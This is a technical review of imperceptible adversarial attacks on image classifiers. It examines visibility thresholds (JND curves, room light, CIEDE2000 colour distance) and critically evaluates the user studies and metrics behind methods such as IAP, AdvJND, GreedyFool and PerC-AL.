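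Croce and Hein did not test the bound with human viewers, and by their own judgement it did not guarantee invisibility. They found that the gradient attack's marks were more visible than those of CornerSearch with the same κ. The gradient attack always changed as many pixels as it was allowed, and it sometimes pushed neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which increased the contrast between them. A separate limit on each pixel can't prevent this added contrast, because it depends on how adjacent changes combine. Lowering κ from 0.4 to 0.25 made the marks on CIFAR-10 less visible but also made the attack fail more often.

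### IAP: an invisible patch

An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region of the image, usually with no limit on how much the pixels there may change. Early patches looked like bright stickers. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) wanted a patch that people would not notice but that still made the network choose a particular wrong class. They first chose a location and then gradually changed the pixels there.

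The choice of place uses a sensitivity map similar to the sigma-map,

Sens = 1 / (σ + λ),

where σ is again the square root of the smaller of the horizontal and vertical standard deviations, averaged over the colour channels. Here λ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. A second map, J, shows how much each part of the image contributes to the network's recognition of the correct class. The attack slides a window of 84 by 84 pixels over the image, which measures 224 by 224, and selects the position with the largest sum of J / Sens. The patch covers 14% of the picture and tends to land where the image is rough and the network relies on it. Brightness plays no part in this step.

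It enters in the update rule. If p is a pixel value in the patch, which starts as the original value, each step computes

p ← p − η · ḡ · p / Sens = p · [1 − η · ḡ · (σ + λ)].

Here η is the step size and ḡ is the gradient of the loss averaged over the three colour channels. Dutta and Zhang's formula changes every channel by the same factor, although they write that averaging changes every channel by the same amount and so preserves the base colour. An equal factor preserves colour better, since equal amounts would make the green pixel in the earlier example paler.

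The rule multiplies pixel values, as MultAV does, but the factor depends on texture and the total change is not clipped. After many small steps, the logarithm of p has changed by roughly −η(σ + λ) times the sum of all the gradients. To limit the change, the loss instead includes a penalty equal to the average change in the patch, weighted by Sens. The attack also stops once the network reaches 90% confidence in the target class, which took 379 steps on average for one of the models. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that single pixels may still become unnaturally bright or dark beside their neighbours.

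IAP succeeded on at least 99.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs against each of four networks, with "toaster" as the target class. Among the rival attacks, MPGD produced the least visible patches according to the metrics. It applies the standard additive attack, with a limit of 16/255, inside a patch, and it succeeded on 70.5% to 98.8% of the images. LPIPS measured inside the patch ranged from 0.06 to 0.23 for IAP and from 0.19 to 0.32 for MPGD.

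### The user study

Dutta and Zhang also tested IAP with viewers. All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one attacked image. Ten pairs used MPGD and ten used IAP. Participants could answer that the left image was adversarial, the right one was, both looked clean, or both looked adversarial. On average, they identified the attacked image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the MPGD pairs. If everyone answered every question, 4.2% is about 12 of the 280 IAP answers.

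The test was demanding because the viewers knew what adversarial noise looks like and had the clean original beside the attacked copy. The result is therefore good evidence that IAP's patches are much less conspicuous than MPGD's.

The 4.2% score does not show that viewers saw no difference, though. Someone who picked left or right at random would be correct half the time, so a score this low means that most people chose one of the other answers, mainly "both clean". That option lets a viewer with a faint suspicion decline to guess. In a two-choice test, the same viewers might score 50%, which would mean that they saw nothing, or perhaps 65%. If the share of answers that picked the wrong image was also close to 4.2%, the correct answers were probably guesses, but Dutta and Zhang's discussion does not give that share.

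MPGD was also an easy baseline to beat. Its noise limit is twice the usual one, and it fills a square with noise next to untouched parts of the picture, so the border may make the patch noticeable. The paper does not report whether MPGD's patches covered the same places as IAP's. If they did not, the study compares patch locations as well as attack methods.

### Defences that look for patches

Patch defences usually search for a conspicuous region and then remove or repair it. IAP still produced the target class in most cases against six of these defences, while each rival attack largely failed against at least one. IAP probably succeeded because it leaves no region that stands out. In about 70% of IAP's images, the point that contributed most to the network's decision lay outside the patch.

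But MPGD's patches, which viewers spotted almost every time, also succeeded in at least 79% of cases against four of the six defences.

### Intensity or texture

Perturbation sensitivity uses only texture, so any gain from it does not come directly from intensity. The sigma-map and IAP combine texture and intensity, and none of their published experiments isolates the effect of either. Croce and Hein have a version without the intensity factor, but they use it only on greyscale digits, and they use the version with the factor only on colour photographs. The difference in success between MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore does not show the effect of intensity.

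Two of Dutta and Zhang's ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method, come closer. The first varies the weight of the penalty, which depends on texture but not intensity. Setting the weight to zero gave an LPIPS of 0.111 inside the patch, and the best non-zero weight gave 0.108, so the penalty contributes almost nothing. The texture term in the update rule may already have the same effect, since it was active in all these runs. The same model and dataset gave 0.070 in the main results, so some other setting must have differed.

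The second ablation replaces the update rule with the general-purpose optimiser Adam. LPIPS rose from 0.070 to 0.662 and SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.13, while the success rate barely changed. Dutta and Zhang reasonably conclude that most of the invisibility comes from their update rule, but switching to Adam removes the intensity factor, the texture factor and the averaging over colour channels all at once, and also lets pixels drift much further from their original values. On the same network, MPGD had an LPIPS of 0.20 with a plain limit of 16 code values and no adjustment for intensity or texture, although it succeeded less often. Much of the gap between Adam and IAP may therefore come from keeping the changes small.

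The formulas suggest that both factors matter. In the sigma-map, the texture factor is about 8 times as large for a standard deviation of 50 code values as for the slight noise on the wall. The intensity factor is 11.5 times as large at code 230 as at code 20. To separate their effects on viewers, a researcher could run the same attack with a constant limit and with limits proportional to σ, x, and σx. If the limits were scaled so that the attacks succeeded equally often, a two-choice test would show how much each factor helps to hide the noise.

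## Visibility thresholds measured on screens

Engineers can make image files smaller by letting errors fall where people overlook them. To find those places, some engineers measured how large an error has to be before people see it, and turned the results into formulas that give a just noticeable difference (JND) for every pixel. Some attacks on vision models also use these formulas. The formulas allow the most noise in smooth shadows, which is nearly the opposite of the ratio bound and the shadow-adaptive limit in dark regions.

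### The luminance-adaptation curve

Most of these attacks rely on a curve by Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder*, who designed a compression method that drops details viewers would not miss. If b is the average code value around a pixel, the threshold in code values is

T(b) = 17 · (1 − √(b/127)) + 3 for b up to 127, and

T(b) = 3 · (b − 127)/128 + 3 above it.

The threshold is 20 on a black background, falls to a minimum of 3 at code 127, and rises again to 6 on white.

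Liu and colleagues use this form of the curve in their GreedyFool attack and confirm the minimum of 3. Wu, Shi and Lin (2019), in *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, credit the curve to Chou and Li but print the dark half without the "+ 3". The omission looks like a misprint, because without the "+ 3" the threshold would be zero at code 127 and jump to 3 at the next code. The omission matters because at least one attack paper prints the same shortened formula.

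Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) report in *Perception Improvement for Free*, an attack paper discussed below, that the thresholds come from viewing tests on uniform backgrounds. Wu and colleagues illustrate such a test with a black square whose centre is slightly brighter. They follow an international standard and seat viewers at a distance of four times the image's height. Nobody could see the centre at code 5, and people could hardly see it at code 15 even when staring. At code 30, most saw it easily. The curve's threshold of 20 fits between 15 and 30.

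The test uses a brighter square, which is a single large patch, but attackers apply its results to noise that varies from pixel to pixel. The curve also measures brightness in code values, so the amount of light at each threshold depends on the screen. When presenting the curve, neither paper gives the screen's luminance or the amount of light the screen reflected.

### Agreement in bright regions, reversal in dark ones

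The bright half of the curve simplifies to

T(b) = 3 · (b + 1)/128,

which is almost exactly proportional to b. A proportional rule set to 3 code values at 127 allows 3b/127. At code 230 both rules allow 5.4 code values, and at white both allow 6. Above middle grey, the curve is therefore Weber's law applied to code values, with a fraction of about 2.3%.

Below middle grey, the proportional rule's threshold falls as the background gets darker, while the curve's rises. At code 64 the proportional rule allows 1.5 code values and the curve allows 7.9. At code 20 they allow 0.5 and 13.3, and on black they allow 0 and 20. As a share of the background, the curve's threshold grows from 2.4% at code 127 to 66% at code 20. Wu and colleagues describe the same pattern, with a Weber fraction that is constant in bright surroundings and rises as the background gets darker.

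The difference is large enough to reverse which parts of a picture an attack should change most. In the earlier example of a picture half at code 30 and half at code 180, the shadow-adaptive attack allowed 0.94 code values in the shadow and 5.65 in the light, whereas the curve allows 11.7 in the shadow and 4.2 in the light. The curve also changes the assessment of the usual uniform budget of eight code values, which stays below the threshold on smooth backgrounds up to about code 63 and exceeds it on all brighter ones.

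### What reflected room light explains

Reflected room light hides changes most in dark regions. In the three-pixel example from the first section, a reflection of 5% of white reduced the dark pixel's step to 8%, below the middle pixel's 11%. By Weber's law, the change in the dark pixel therefore became harder to see than the change in the middle pixel.

The same calculation can produce a threshold curve. Raising the code value from 127 to 130 increases the luminance of an sRGB screen by 5.2% in a dark room. The table gives the number of code values that produce the same relative change on other backgrounds, first in a dark room and then with reflected light. In each column, the reference is the change that 3 code values produce at code 127. One column replaces the sRGB curve with the 2.5-power curve that Poynton gives for cathode-ray tubes, because the measurements were made when those screens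 were in use.

| Background code | Proportional rule | sRGB, dark room | sRGB, 1% reflected | sRGB, 5% reflected | 2.5-power screen, 5% reflected | Chou and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 22.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 13.3 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 127 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 230 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Assuming only Weber's law, the calculation gives a higher threshold at code 20 than at code 127 when reflected light is 5%. Reflected light can therefore explain the direction of the reversal, but not its full size on an sRGB screen, where raising the threshold at code 20 to 13 would require a reflection of about two thirds of white.

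The cathode-ray tube explains part of the gap between the predicted and measured thresholds. Its light output rises more slowly near black than the sRGB curve, so a small step in code value adds less light there. With 5% reflected light, this predicts a threshold of 22.6 on black, close to the measured 20, but only 3.0 at code 64, where the threshold curve gives 7.9. Other causes could include a screen brightness control set too low, which merges the darkest codes into black, or glare inside the eye from brighter surroundings. The square-root law for dim light would not explain the gap by itself, since it predicts a threshold of about 3.8 code values at code 20 on an sRGB screen in a dark room.

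### Brighter screens and high dynamic range

A modern screen can be much brighter than the sRGB reference white of 80 cd/m². Reflected light of 4 cd/m² is 5% of that white but only 1% of a 400 cd/m² white. In the table, raising the white from 80 to 400 cd/m² with the same reflected light lowers the threshold at code 20 from 4.4 code values to 1.6. Anti-reflective glass and screens that emit almost no light at code 0, such as an OLED phone in a dark room, lower it further.

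Noise at the curve's limit could then be obvious. On an ideal sRGB screen in a dark room, raising a pixel from code 20 by the permitted 13.3 more than doubles its light, while the permitted steps at codes 128 and 230 each add about 5%. An attacker who publishes a picture can't choose the viewer's screen, so the safe limit in shadows is the one for the darkest room and the best display.

High-dynamic-range video usually has at least ten bits per channel, so it has at least four code values for each one in an 8-bit file, and its encoding differs from sRGB. In the common PQ encoding, each code stands for an absolute luminance of up to 10,000 cd/m². The midpoint of the scale is about 92 cd/m², compared with about 17 for code 127 on the reference sRGB screen. Applying the Chou and Li formula to rescaled PQ codes would therefore move its minimum to a luminance more than five times as high, and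 no measurement supports that shift. Thresholds in physical luminance would carry over more easily, but the attacker would need to know the details of the screen and the room.

### Adding texture to the threshold

The curve applies to smooth backgrounds. To cover the rest of the picture, Chou and Li combine it with contrast masking. Their measure of local contrast, LC, comes from four small filters that compare the pixels on opposite sides of a point in four directions. The largest of the four differences gives a masking threshold of

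CM = 0.115 · LC,

and the final threshold is the larger of T and CM. A difference of 100 code values across the point thus allows noise of 11.5.

Under this rule, either brightness or texture sets the limit, depending on the part of the picture. At code 127, texture sets the limit once LC exceeds 26, a modest difference. At code 20, LC must reach 115, so brightness sets the limit almost everywhere in a shadow, even on quite rough surfaces. The sigma-map and perturbation sensitivity behave differently, since both cut the noise sharply wherever a dark surface is smooth.

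A later model from video compression adds the two thresholds and subtracts part of the overlap:

JND = T + CM − c · min(T, CM).

Wu and colleagues give c as 0.25, and Wang, Feng and colleagues use 0.3. The model also lowers CM along strong edges, where the original rule allowed too much noise. With c = 0.3, a spot at code 127 with an LC of 100 may change by 13.6 code values instead of 11.5.

Even the corrected formulas treat all texture of equal contrast alike. Wu and colleagues found that random texture hides noise well, while regular stripes hide it poorly despite their higher contrast. Their model therefore adds a measure of how unpredictable the pattern is. To show the effect of such a threshold map, they added the same amount of noise to two copies of a picture, once evenly and once in proportion to the map. Both copies had a PSNR of 26.84 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change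 of 11.6 code values. They describe the noise in the second copy as almost invisible. The comparison is fair for random noise, but an attacker also needs the noise to fall where the model under attack is sensitive.

### Noise scaled to the threshold

The spatial attack in *Perception Improvement for Free* uses the additive combination. At each of ten steps it moves every pixel in the direction of the gradient's sign, by an amount proportional to that pixel's JND:

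xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (α/10) · JND · sign(gradient).

The three colour channels share one threshold map, computed from a greyscale copy. The factor α ranges from 2.2 to 2.35 in the main experiments, so the total change can be more than twice the threshold. On a smooth surface with α = 2.35, the full curve would allow a change of about 31 code values at code 20, 7 at 127 and 13 at 230. The attack therefore redistributes visible noise rather than keeping it below the threshold. Wang, Feng and colleagues justify this with informal trials in which occasionally exceeding the threshold didn't severely degrade the picture.

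Their paper prints the shortened formula. If the software also used it, smooth grey areas just below code value 127 received almost no noise, while those just above it could change by about seven code values.

A second version of the attack works on frequencies. It divides the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and converts each block into a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. It then changes the strength of each pattern according to how poorly people see it. To set the threshold, the attack multiplies a factor for the eye's sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns by another for contrast masking. As the paper describes it, this threshold doesn't depend on brightness.

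Wang, Feng and colleagues computed the noise on one ImageNet classifier and tested whether it fooled six others. They adjusted the attacks to have similar average success rates and asked ten volunteers to rate the pictures. Volunteers saw an attacked image beside its original for two seconds and scored the distortion from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible).

| Base attack | Uniform limit: success, rating | Spatial JND: success, rating | Frequency JND: success, rating |
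|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (FGSM) | 27.8%, 1.79 | 27.8%, 2.88 | 29.8%, 3.79 |
| With momentum (MIM) | 38.6%, 2.12 | 38.8%, 3.17 | 39.5%, 3.80 |
| With varied inputs (DIM) | 49.5%, 2.15 | 50.3%, 3.15 | 50.5%, 3.58 |

At similar attack success, the spatial JND raised the rating by about one point for each attack. Ratings are better evidence than example pictures or an image-quality metric, although there were only ten raters. The result doesn't show that brightness caused the improvement, because the threshold map combines brightness with texture. The frequency version, which doesn't use the brightness curve, did even better.

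The ratings also limit the claim that the noise is invisible. A score of 3 means acceptable distortion and 4 means slight distortion, so viewers generally saw the noise even in the frequency version. That version's success rates match the original attack's overall but differ by classifier. With varied inputs, the rate fell from 73.6% to 60.5% against one ordinary classifier and rose from 32.1% to 49.2% against one with adversarial training. The spatial version's rates stayed much closer to the original attack's on each classifier.

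Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the invisibility of adversarial examples with perceptually adaptive perturbation*, also use the JND as a separate limit for each pixel. Their Perceptual Sensitive Attack pulls the noise back within those limits, and an adjustable coefficient sets the trade-off between visibility and success against unknown models. They report that its LPIPS was 8% lower on average than that of leading attacks of this type. An 8% reduction would lower a score of 0.24, the average in the RAID collection at 16/255, to 0.22.

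### The threshold as a filter

*SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that predict how good a picture looks without comparing it to an original. Websites may use such models to rank images. The attack estimates the unknown model's gradient from several known models and changes each value by ε = 0.03, about 7.7 code values. It then removes the noise completely wherever the visibility threshold (JND) is below ε. A second filter removes the noise where the estimated gradient is very small.

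If the threshold map contained only the Chou and Li curve, a smooth surface would keep the full noise up to code 67 and lose all of it above that. The curve's maximum in bright regions is 6, so it never reaches 7.7 there. Pixels just above and just below the cut-off would therefore be treated very differently, although a viewer would barely notice a difference between them. Texture raises the threshold and allows noise again in rougher areas.

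The paper measures each filter separately on one target model. The l-1 figures in the table are consistent with an average change in code values. The last column is the rank correlation between the model's scores before and after the attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Filters | Noise (l-1) | SSIM | LPIPS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.84 | 0.749 | 0.314 | 0.522 |
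| JND only | 5.51 | 0.808 | 0.290 | 0.629 |
| Gradient only | 6.50 | 0.817 | 0.261 | 0.684 |
| Both | 4.54 | 0.857 | 0.235 | 0.562 |

The JND filter removed 30% of the noise and improved both quality scores. The gradient filter, which is not based on human vision, removed only 17% and improved the scores more. By these metrics, the JND filter's gain may come mainly from reducing the noise rather than from its choice of pixels. Viewers could judge differently, but Liu, Li and colleagues rely on metrics and example pictures. They accept a weaker attack in exchange for a better-looking image.

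### The threshold as a set of weights

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, discard the threshold's absolute size. They compute a map from the larger of a texture term and a brightness term, square it, and scale it so that its maximum equals the ordinary budget ε. They then divide any value below ε/2 by four. Both the squaring and the division concentrate the noise on the pixels with the highest thresholds.

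If a picture contains only smooth areas at codes 20, 127 and 230, and the brightness term is the Chou and Li curve, AdvJND with ε = 0.1 (25.5 code values) changes the dark area by 25.5, the middle one by 0.3 and the bright one by 1.1. The change in the dark area is almost twice its threshold. If the picture also contains a sharp edge with a threshold of 23, that edge gets the full 25.5 and the change in the dark area drops to about 2.1. One strong edge can therefore change the noise everywhere else, even though it doesn't affect what people can see in a distant shadow.

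The published tests use a large budget of ε = 0.2, or 51 code values. The table shows how often the classifiers still recognised the attacked images, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Dataset | No attack | Single step | Single step with JND | Repeated steps | Repeated steps with JND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3% | 12.9% | 29.5% | 5.7% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.4% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
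| ImageNet subset | 97.8% | 43.6% | 58.5% | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The attack with repeated steps lost almost nothing on photographs but about 11 percentage points on pictures of clothing. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the smooth backgrounds and simple textures of the clothing images, which leave few places with a high relative threshold.

According to the AdvJND paper, the repeated JND attack at ε = 0.2 looks about as good as the uniform attack at ε = 0.01 but fools the network more often. This would be a considerable gain if viewers agreed. The paper supports the claim with enlarged examples and a comparison of edge directions before and after the attack. The edge comparison favours AdvJND by design, because putting noise on existing edges and leaving smooth areas alone disturbs the pattern of edges least. The paper also shows a picture with random noise before and after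 limiting the noise by the JND map, but unlike the demonstration by Wu and colleagues, it doesn't keep the amount of noise equal.

GreedyFool (unrelated to a later sparse attack of the same name) uses the threshold to estimate how visible each pixel change is. In Weber's law, a small change ΔI at intensity I produces a sensation of ΔI / I. Liu and colleagues replace I with the threshold JND(I), and for a larger change they sum 1/JND over all the code values it passes through. A step of one code value at code 20 therefore counts less than a quarter as much as one at code 127. The attack divides this sum by the local standard deviation to account for texture, and weights the red, green and blue channels by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114.

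Adding up thresholds in this way assumes, as Fechner did, that every just noticeable step adds the same amount of sensation. The curve shows how large a change must be to become visible, but not how conspicuous a much larger change is, and GreedyFool's changes go far beyond the range of the threshold data. On the small CIFAR-10 pictures, it typically alters only one or two pixels, and in one example it changes a single pixel by 210 code values, over ten times the curve's highest threshold.

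The attack, which doesn't need gradients, tries 12,000 combinations of position and colour, ranks them by how much they lower the model's confidence relative to their penalty, and adds the best ones until the model makes a mistake. It succeeded on all 1,000 test images, which is less surprising given that the total penalty has no limit.

Sixty participants then scored the difference between originals and attacked copies from 0 to 10, with five seconds for each. In all ten image classes, GreedyFool received a lower average score than both the attack based on perturbation sensitivity and a single-pixel attack. Since perturbation sensitivity uses texture alone, GreedyFool's lower scores could come from its brightness curve. But GreedyFool also weights colours differently and searches for pixels in a different way, so the test doesn't show which of these differences lowered the scores.

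### Scores that share the attack's assumptions

Liu and colleagues also compare attacks by the quantity that GreedyFool minimises. On one ImageNet photograph, GreedyFool scored 49.8 and three other attacks scored between 137 and 432. GreedyFool should do well on a quantity it minimises, so these scores add little to the participants' ratings.

*Minimum Noticeable Difference based Adversarial Privacy Preserving Image Generation* (Sun, Jin and Lin, 2022) presents a method for hiding people's identities from recognition software without spoiling their photographs. The method misleads the network while minimising the sum of three quantities: the total change, the loss in SSIM and the change in edge strength. Despite its name, it doesn't use the brightness curve or any measured threshold. Sun and colleagues score the results by PSNR and SSIM, so one of their measures is again a quantity that the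 method optimises.

On 100 ImageNet photographs, with any wrong class counting as success, the full method reached a PSNR of 48.6 decibels, compared with 34.9 for the best competing method. With all three quality terms switched off, it still reached 47.6. Most of the advantage therefore came from how the method searches, probably because it takes very small steps while the competing methods use a fixed budget. The quality terms helped more on faces, where they raised PSNR from 34.3 to 38.4 decibels and SSIM from 0.83 to 0.97.

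Viewers compared eight photographs side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for equal quality and 1 for slightly better. When the attack aimed at a particular wrong class, they preferred the method by 1.6 to 2.1 points. When the attack could produce any wrong class, the preference shrank to between 0.2 and 0.4 points, even though the method's large PSNR lead over each rival was slightly larger still.

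SSIM has a more specific problem as a test of brightness-dependent noise. One part of the formula compares how the pixels vary. For noise with standard deviation n on a surface with standard deviation s, it works out as

(2s² + C) / (2s² + n² + C),

where C is usually 58.5 for 8-bit images. With noise of eight code values, the result is 0.51 on a surface with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.98 on one with a standard deviation of 40. SSIM therefore rewards any attack that moves noise into texture, whether or not people find it harder to see there.

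Brightness enters SSIM only through a comparison of average values, which hardly changes when the noise goes up at some pixels and down at their neighbours. Where the noise does shift the average, SSIM penalises dark areas more. A shift of eight code values lowers the comparison term by 0.054 at code 20 and by 0.0006 at code 230, roughly 90 times less. This is close to a proportional rule, which allows less change in the shadows, whereas the Chou and Li curve allows more. A good SSIM score for a JND attack can therefore support at most its use of texture, not the extra noise it allows in dark regions.

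## Measuring the change as a colour difference

The Chou and Li curve describes grey patches, but attackers mostly work on colour photographs, where the same change in code values can be obvious in one channel and invisible in another. Colour scientists use a more general measure of the change, which is the distance between a pixel's old and new colours in a space where equal distances look about equally different.

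*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that distances between RGB values correlate only weakly with perceived differences, and that RGB does not separate brightness from colour. Its attack uses CIELUV, which the CIE designed to fix both problems. Other attacks use the related space CIELAB, which describes a colour by its lightness L* (0 for black, 100 for white), its position a* between green and red, and its position b* between blue and yellow.

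### Lightness and its weight

If Y is the relative luminance, with white at 1, then

L* = 116 · Y^(1/3) − 16 for Y above 0.0089, and

L* = 903.3 · Y below it.

The straight line near black avoids the cube root's infinite slope at zero.

The simplest colour difference is the straight-line distance in CIELAB. The CIE's latest formula, CIEDE2000, adds five corrections and agrees better with what people see, according to Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*. It splits the difference into lightness, chroma (how far a colour is from grey) and hue, and divides each part by a weight:

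ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R ].

R is a small term for the interaction of chroma and hue. Two greys differ only in lightness, so the formula reduces to ΔL/S_L. The lightness weight is

S_L = 1 + 0.015 · (L̄ − 50)² / √(20 + (L̄ − 50)²),

where L̄ is the average lightness of the two colours. S_L is 1 at a lightness of 50, which is code 119 on an sRGB screen, and rises to about 1.75 at black and white. The table applies both formulas to eight added code values. In the last column, the room adds reflected light equal to 5% of white to every pixel, including white itself.

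| Code value | Lightness L* | Lightness step | S_L | CIEDE2000 | CIEDE2000, 5% reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 28 | 6.3 → 10.3 | 3.9 | 1.62 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 128 → 136 | 53.6 → 56.7 | 3.1 | 1.06 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 230 → 238 | 91.3 → 94.1 | 2.8 | 1.64 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The dark step is the largest when measured by plain lightness, but the middle step is the largest when measured by CIEDE2000, with or without room light. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual interpretation of these numbers: a difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. In a dark room, large patches that differ by this amount would therefore be easy to tell apart at codes 20 and 128 and harder at 230.

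The peak at middle grey may be partly due to the experiments behind the formula. Observers typically compared samples on a mid-grey background, and people see small differences best between shades close to the background's. Pixels in a photograph are rarely surrounded by uniform mid-grey. Inside a large dark area, the eye may be more sensitive to differences between dark shades than S_L implies.

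The formula also gives a limit for each brightness, namely the number of code values that add up to a difference of 1.

| Background code | Limit, dark room | Limit, 5% reflected | Chou and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| 64 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 128 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 230 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

With reflected light, the colour formula's limits come fairly close to the Chou and Li curve, much closer than Weber's law did under the same conditions. The formula and the curve both put the tightest limit near middle grey and the loosest on black. In a dark room the formula's limits rise much less towards black, so it supports extra noise in shadows mainly for screens in lit rooms.

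### Saturated colours and the blue channel

Zhao and colleagues motivate their attack with a small demonstration. They added random noise of up to 15 code values to the green channel of a 20 by 20 pixel patch of saturated green (code values 15, 240 and 15), and added the same noise to the blue channel of another copy. They report that only the noise in the green channel is visible.

CIEDE2000 agrees. Raising green by 15 gives a difference of about 3.2, and raising blue by 15 gives about 0.5. Part of the reason is luminance, since the green step adds about 155 times as much light as the blue one. The blue channel starts near black, where gamma encoding makes a code step very small in physical light, and blue also has the lowest weight in luminance. The rest comes from the chroma weight,

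S_C = 1 + 0.045 · C̄,

where C̄ is the average chroma. For this green it is about 6, so a difference in chroma counts only a sixth as much as it would near grey. Straight-line distance in CIELAB has no such weight and puts the blue step at 2.2, visible at a glance on the usual reading.

Confining noise to the blue channel does not hide it on every colour. On a grey of code 128, adding eight to blue alone gives a CIEDE2000 difference of 4.5, more than the 2.9 for adding eight to all three channels, because it tints the grey. Adding eight to green alone gives 6.8. This fits a limitation that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, that neither their method nor ordinary RGB noise does well in smooth areas with little colour.

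Brightness therefore has a fairly small effect on where this formula allows noise. S_L varies by a factor of 1.75 at most, while S_C is about six times as high for the green patch as for a grey. Croce and Hein's sigma-map is meant to change a pixel's brightness and preserve its colour, but for saturated colours CIEDE2000 gives a smaller difference when the colour changes and the brightness is preserved.

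### PerC-C&W and PerC-AL

To measure a whole image, Zhao and colleagues compute ΔE for every pixel and take the l-2 norm of the results:

C₂ = √(ΔE₁² + ΔE₂² + … + ΔEₙ²).

Their first attack, PerC-C&W, modifies the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for the smallest noise that works instead of filling a fixed budget. The original minimises the squared l-2 size of the noise plus a term for misclassification. PerC-C&W replaces the size with the colour distance and minimises

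C₂ + λ · f(x′), with f(x′) = max(highest other score − target score, −κ).

The scores are the network's raw outputs for each class, before it converts them into probabilities. If the target class scores 9 and the best other class scores 12, f is 3, and narrowing that gap lowers f. Once the target leads by κ, f stops falling, and the attack can improve only by reducing the colour distance. With κ = 0 the network barely misclassifies the image, and a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification.

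The constant λ balances the two terms. The right value varies from image to image, so the attack searches for it in up to nine rounds of 1,000 steps.

PerC-AL avoids this search by working on one goal at a time. It starts from the clean image and repeats the following steps:

1. If the network does not yet make the intended mistake, change the image in the direction that most reduces the loss for the target class.
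2. If it does, change the image in the direction that most reduces C₂.
3. Clip the result to the valid range and round it to 8-bit values.

The attack repeatedly moves the image back and forth across the boundary between right and wrong answers, and returns the successful version with the smallest C₂. Each change has a set l-2 length, which shrinks over the run. The loop includes rounding, so the result still fools the model after being saved as an ordinary uncompressed image. MultAV and the shadow-adaptive attack leave the problem of rounding open.

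### Larger changes at a smaller colour distance

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception V3, an image classifier, on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. The table gives results at each attack's largest search budget. I-FGSM is the repeated sign-based attack, and DDN is an efficient attack that minimises the l-2 norm. In the first three columns of figures, the attacks aimed for a chosen wrong class, and all of them succeeded on every photograph. In the last column, they aimed for any wrong class with high confidence (κ = 40), and each succeeded on at least 98.1% of the photographs.

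| Attack | l-2 size | Largest change, in codes | Colour distance C₂ | C₂ at high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.6 | 318 | 576 |
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114 | 242 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 68 | 136 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 112 | 238 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57 | 115 |

PerC-AL's noise has a 38% larger l-2 norm than DDN's and a largest change more than twice as big, but its colour distance is only about half as large. PerC-AL is also faster than PerC-C&W. It reached a colour distance of 61 in 300 steps, which PerC-C&W did not match with its full search.

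The photographs have 299² pixels, so dividing C₂ by 299 gives a typical difference per pixel (the root mean square). When the attack targets a chosen wrong class, this is 0.38 for C&W and 0.19 for PerC-AL, both well under 1. At high confidence the figures are 0.81 and 0.39. Individual pixels can still be well above 1, but without the high-confidence requirement there may be little visible noise to remove by using the colour distance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may be slight when the noise is small, and they argue for their method mainly in high-confidence attacks.

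As expected, the larger RGB changes made the attack stronger, but only slightly. At κ = 40, PerC-AL's noise also fooled VGG-16, a network it was not computed on, for 7.2% of the 767 photographs (about 55), compared with 5.7% (about 44) for DDN. On ResNet-152, both attacks had a 2.4% success rate. The colour-based attacks also survived JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of code values better than C&W and DDN did. I-FGSM did better than all of them in both respects, but its distortion was much more visible.

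Zhao and colleagues rely on example pictures and on C₂, the colour distance their attacks minimise, and had no viewers rate the images. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) repeats the measurement on ImageNet, counting any wrong class as a success. C&W had a colour distance of 153 and PerC-AL 91, both with success rates of about 99%. The paper's own attack, which puts its noise into fine detail and does not minimise colour distance, reached 124 with a fifth of the steps. An attack can therefore lower this score substantially without a model of colour vision.

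### Other uses of the distance

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) constructs its noise directly in CIELAB and uses the straight-line distance, which takes little computation but is less accurate, as the green patch shows. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* presents a general method that can minimise the accumulated CIEDE2000 distance, the l-1 or l-2 norm, or LPIPS, so a researcher could compare these measures without also changing the search procedure.

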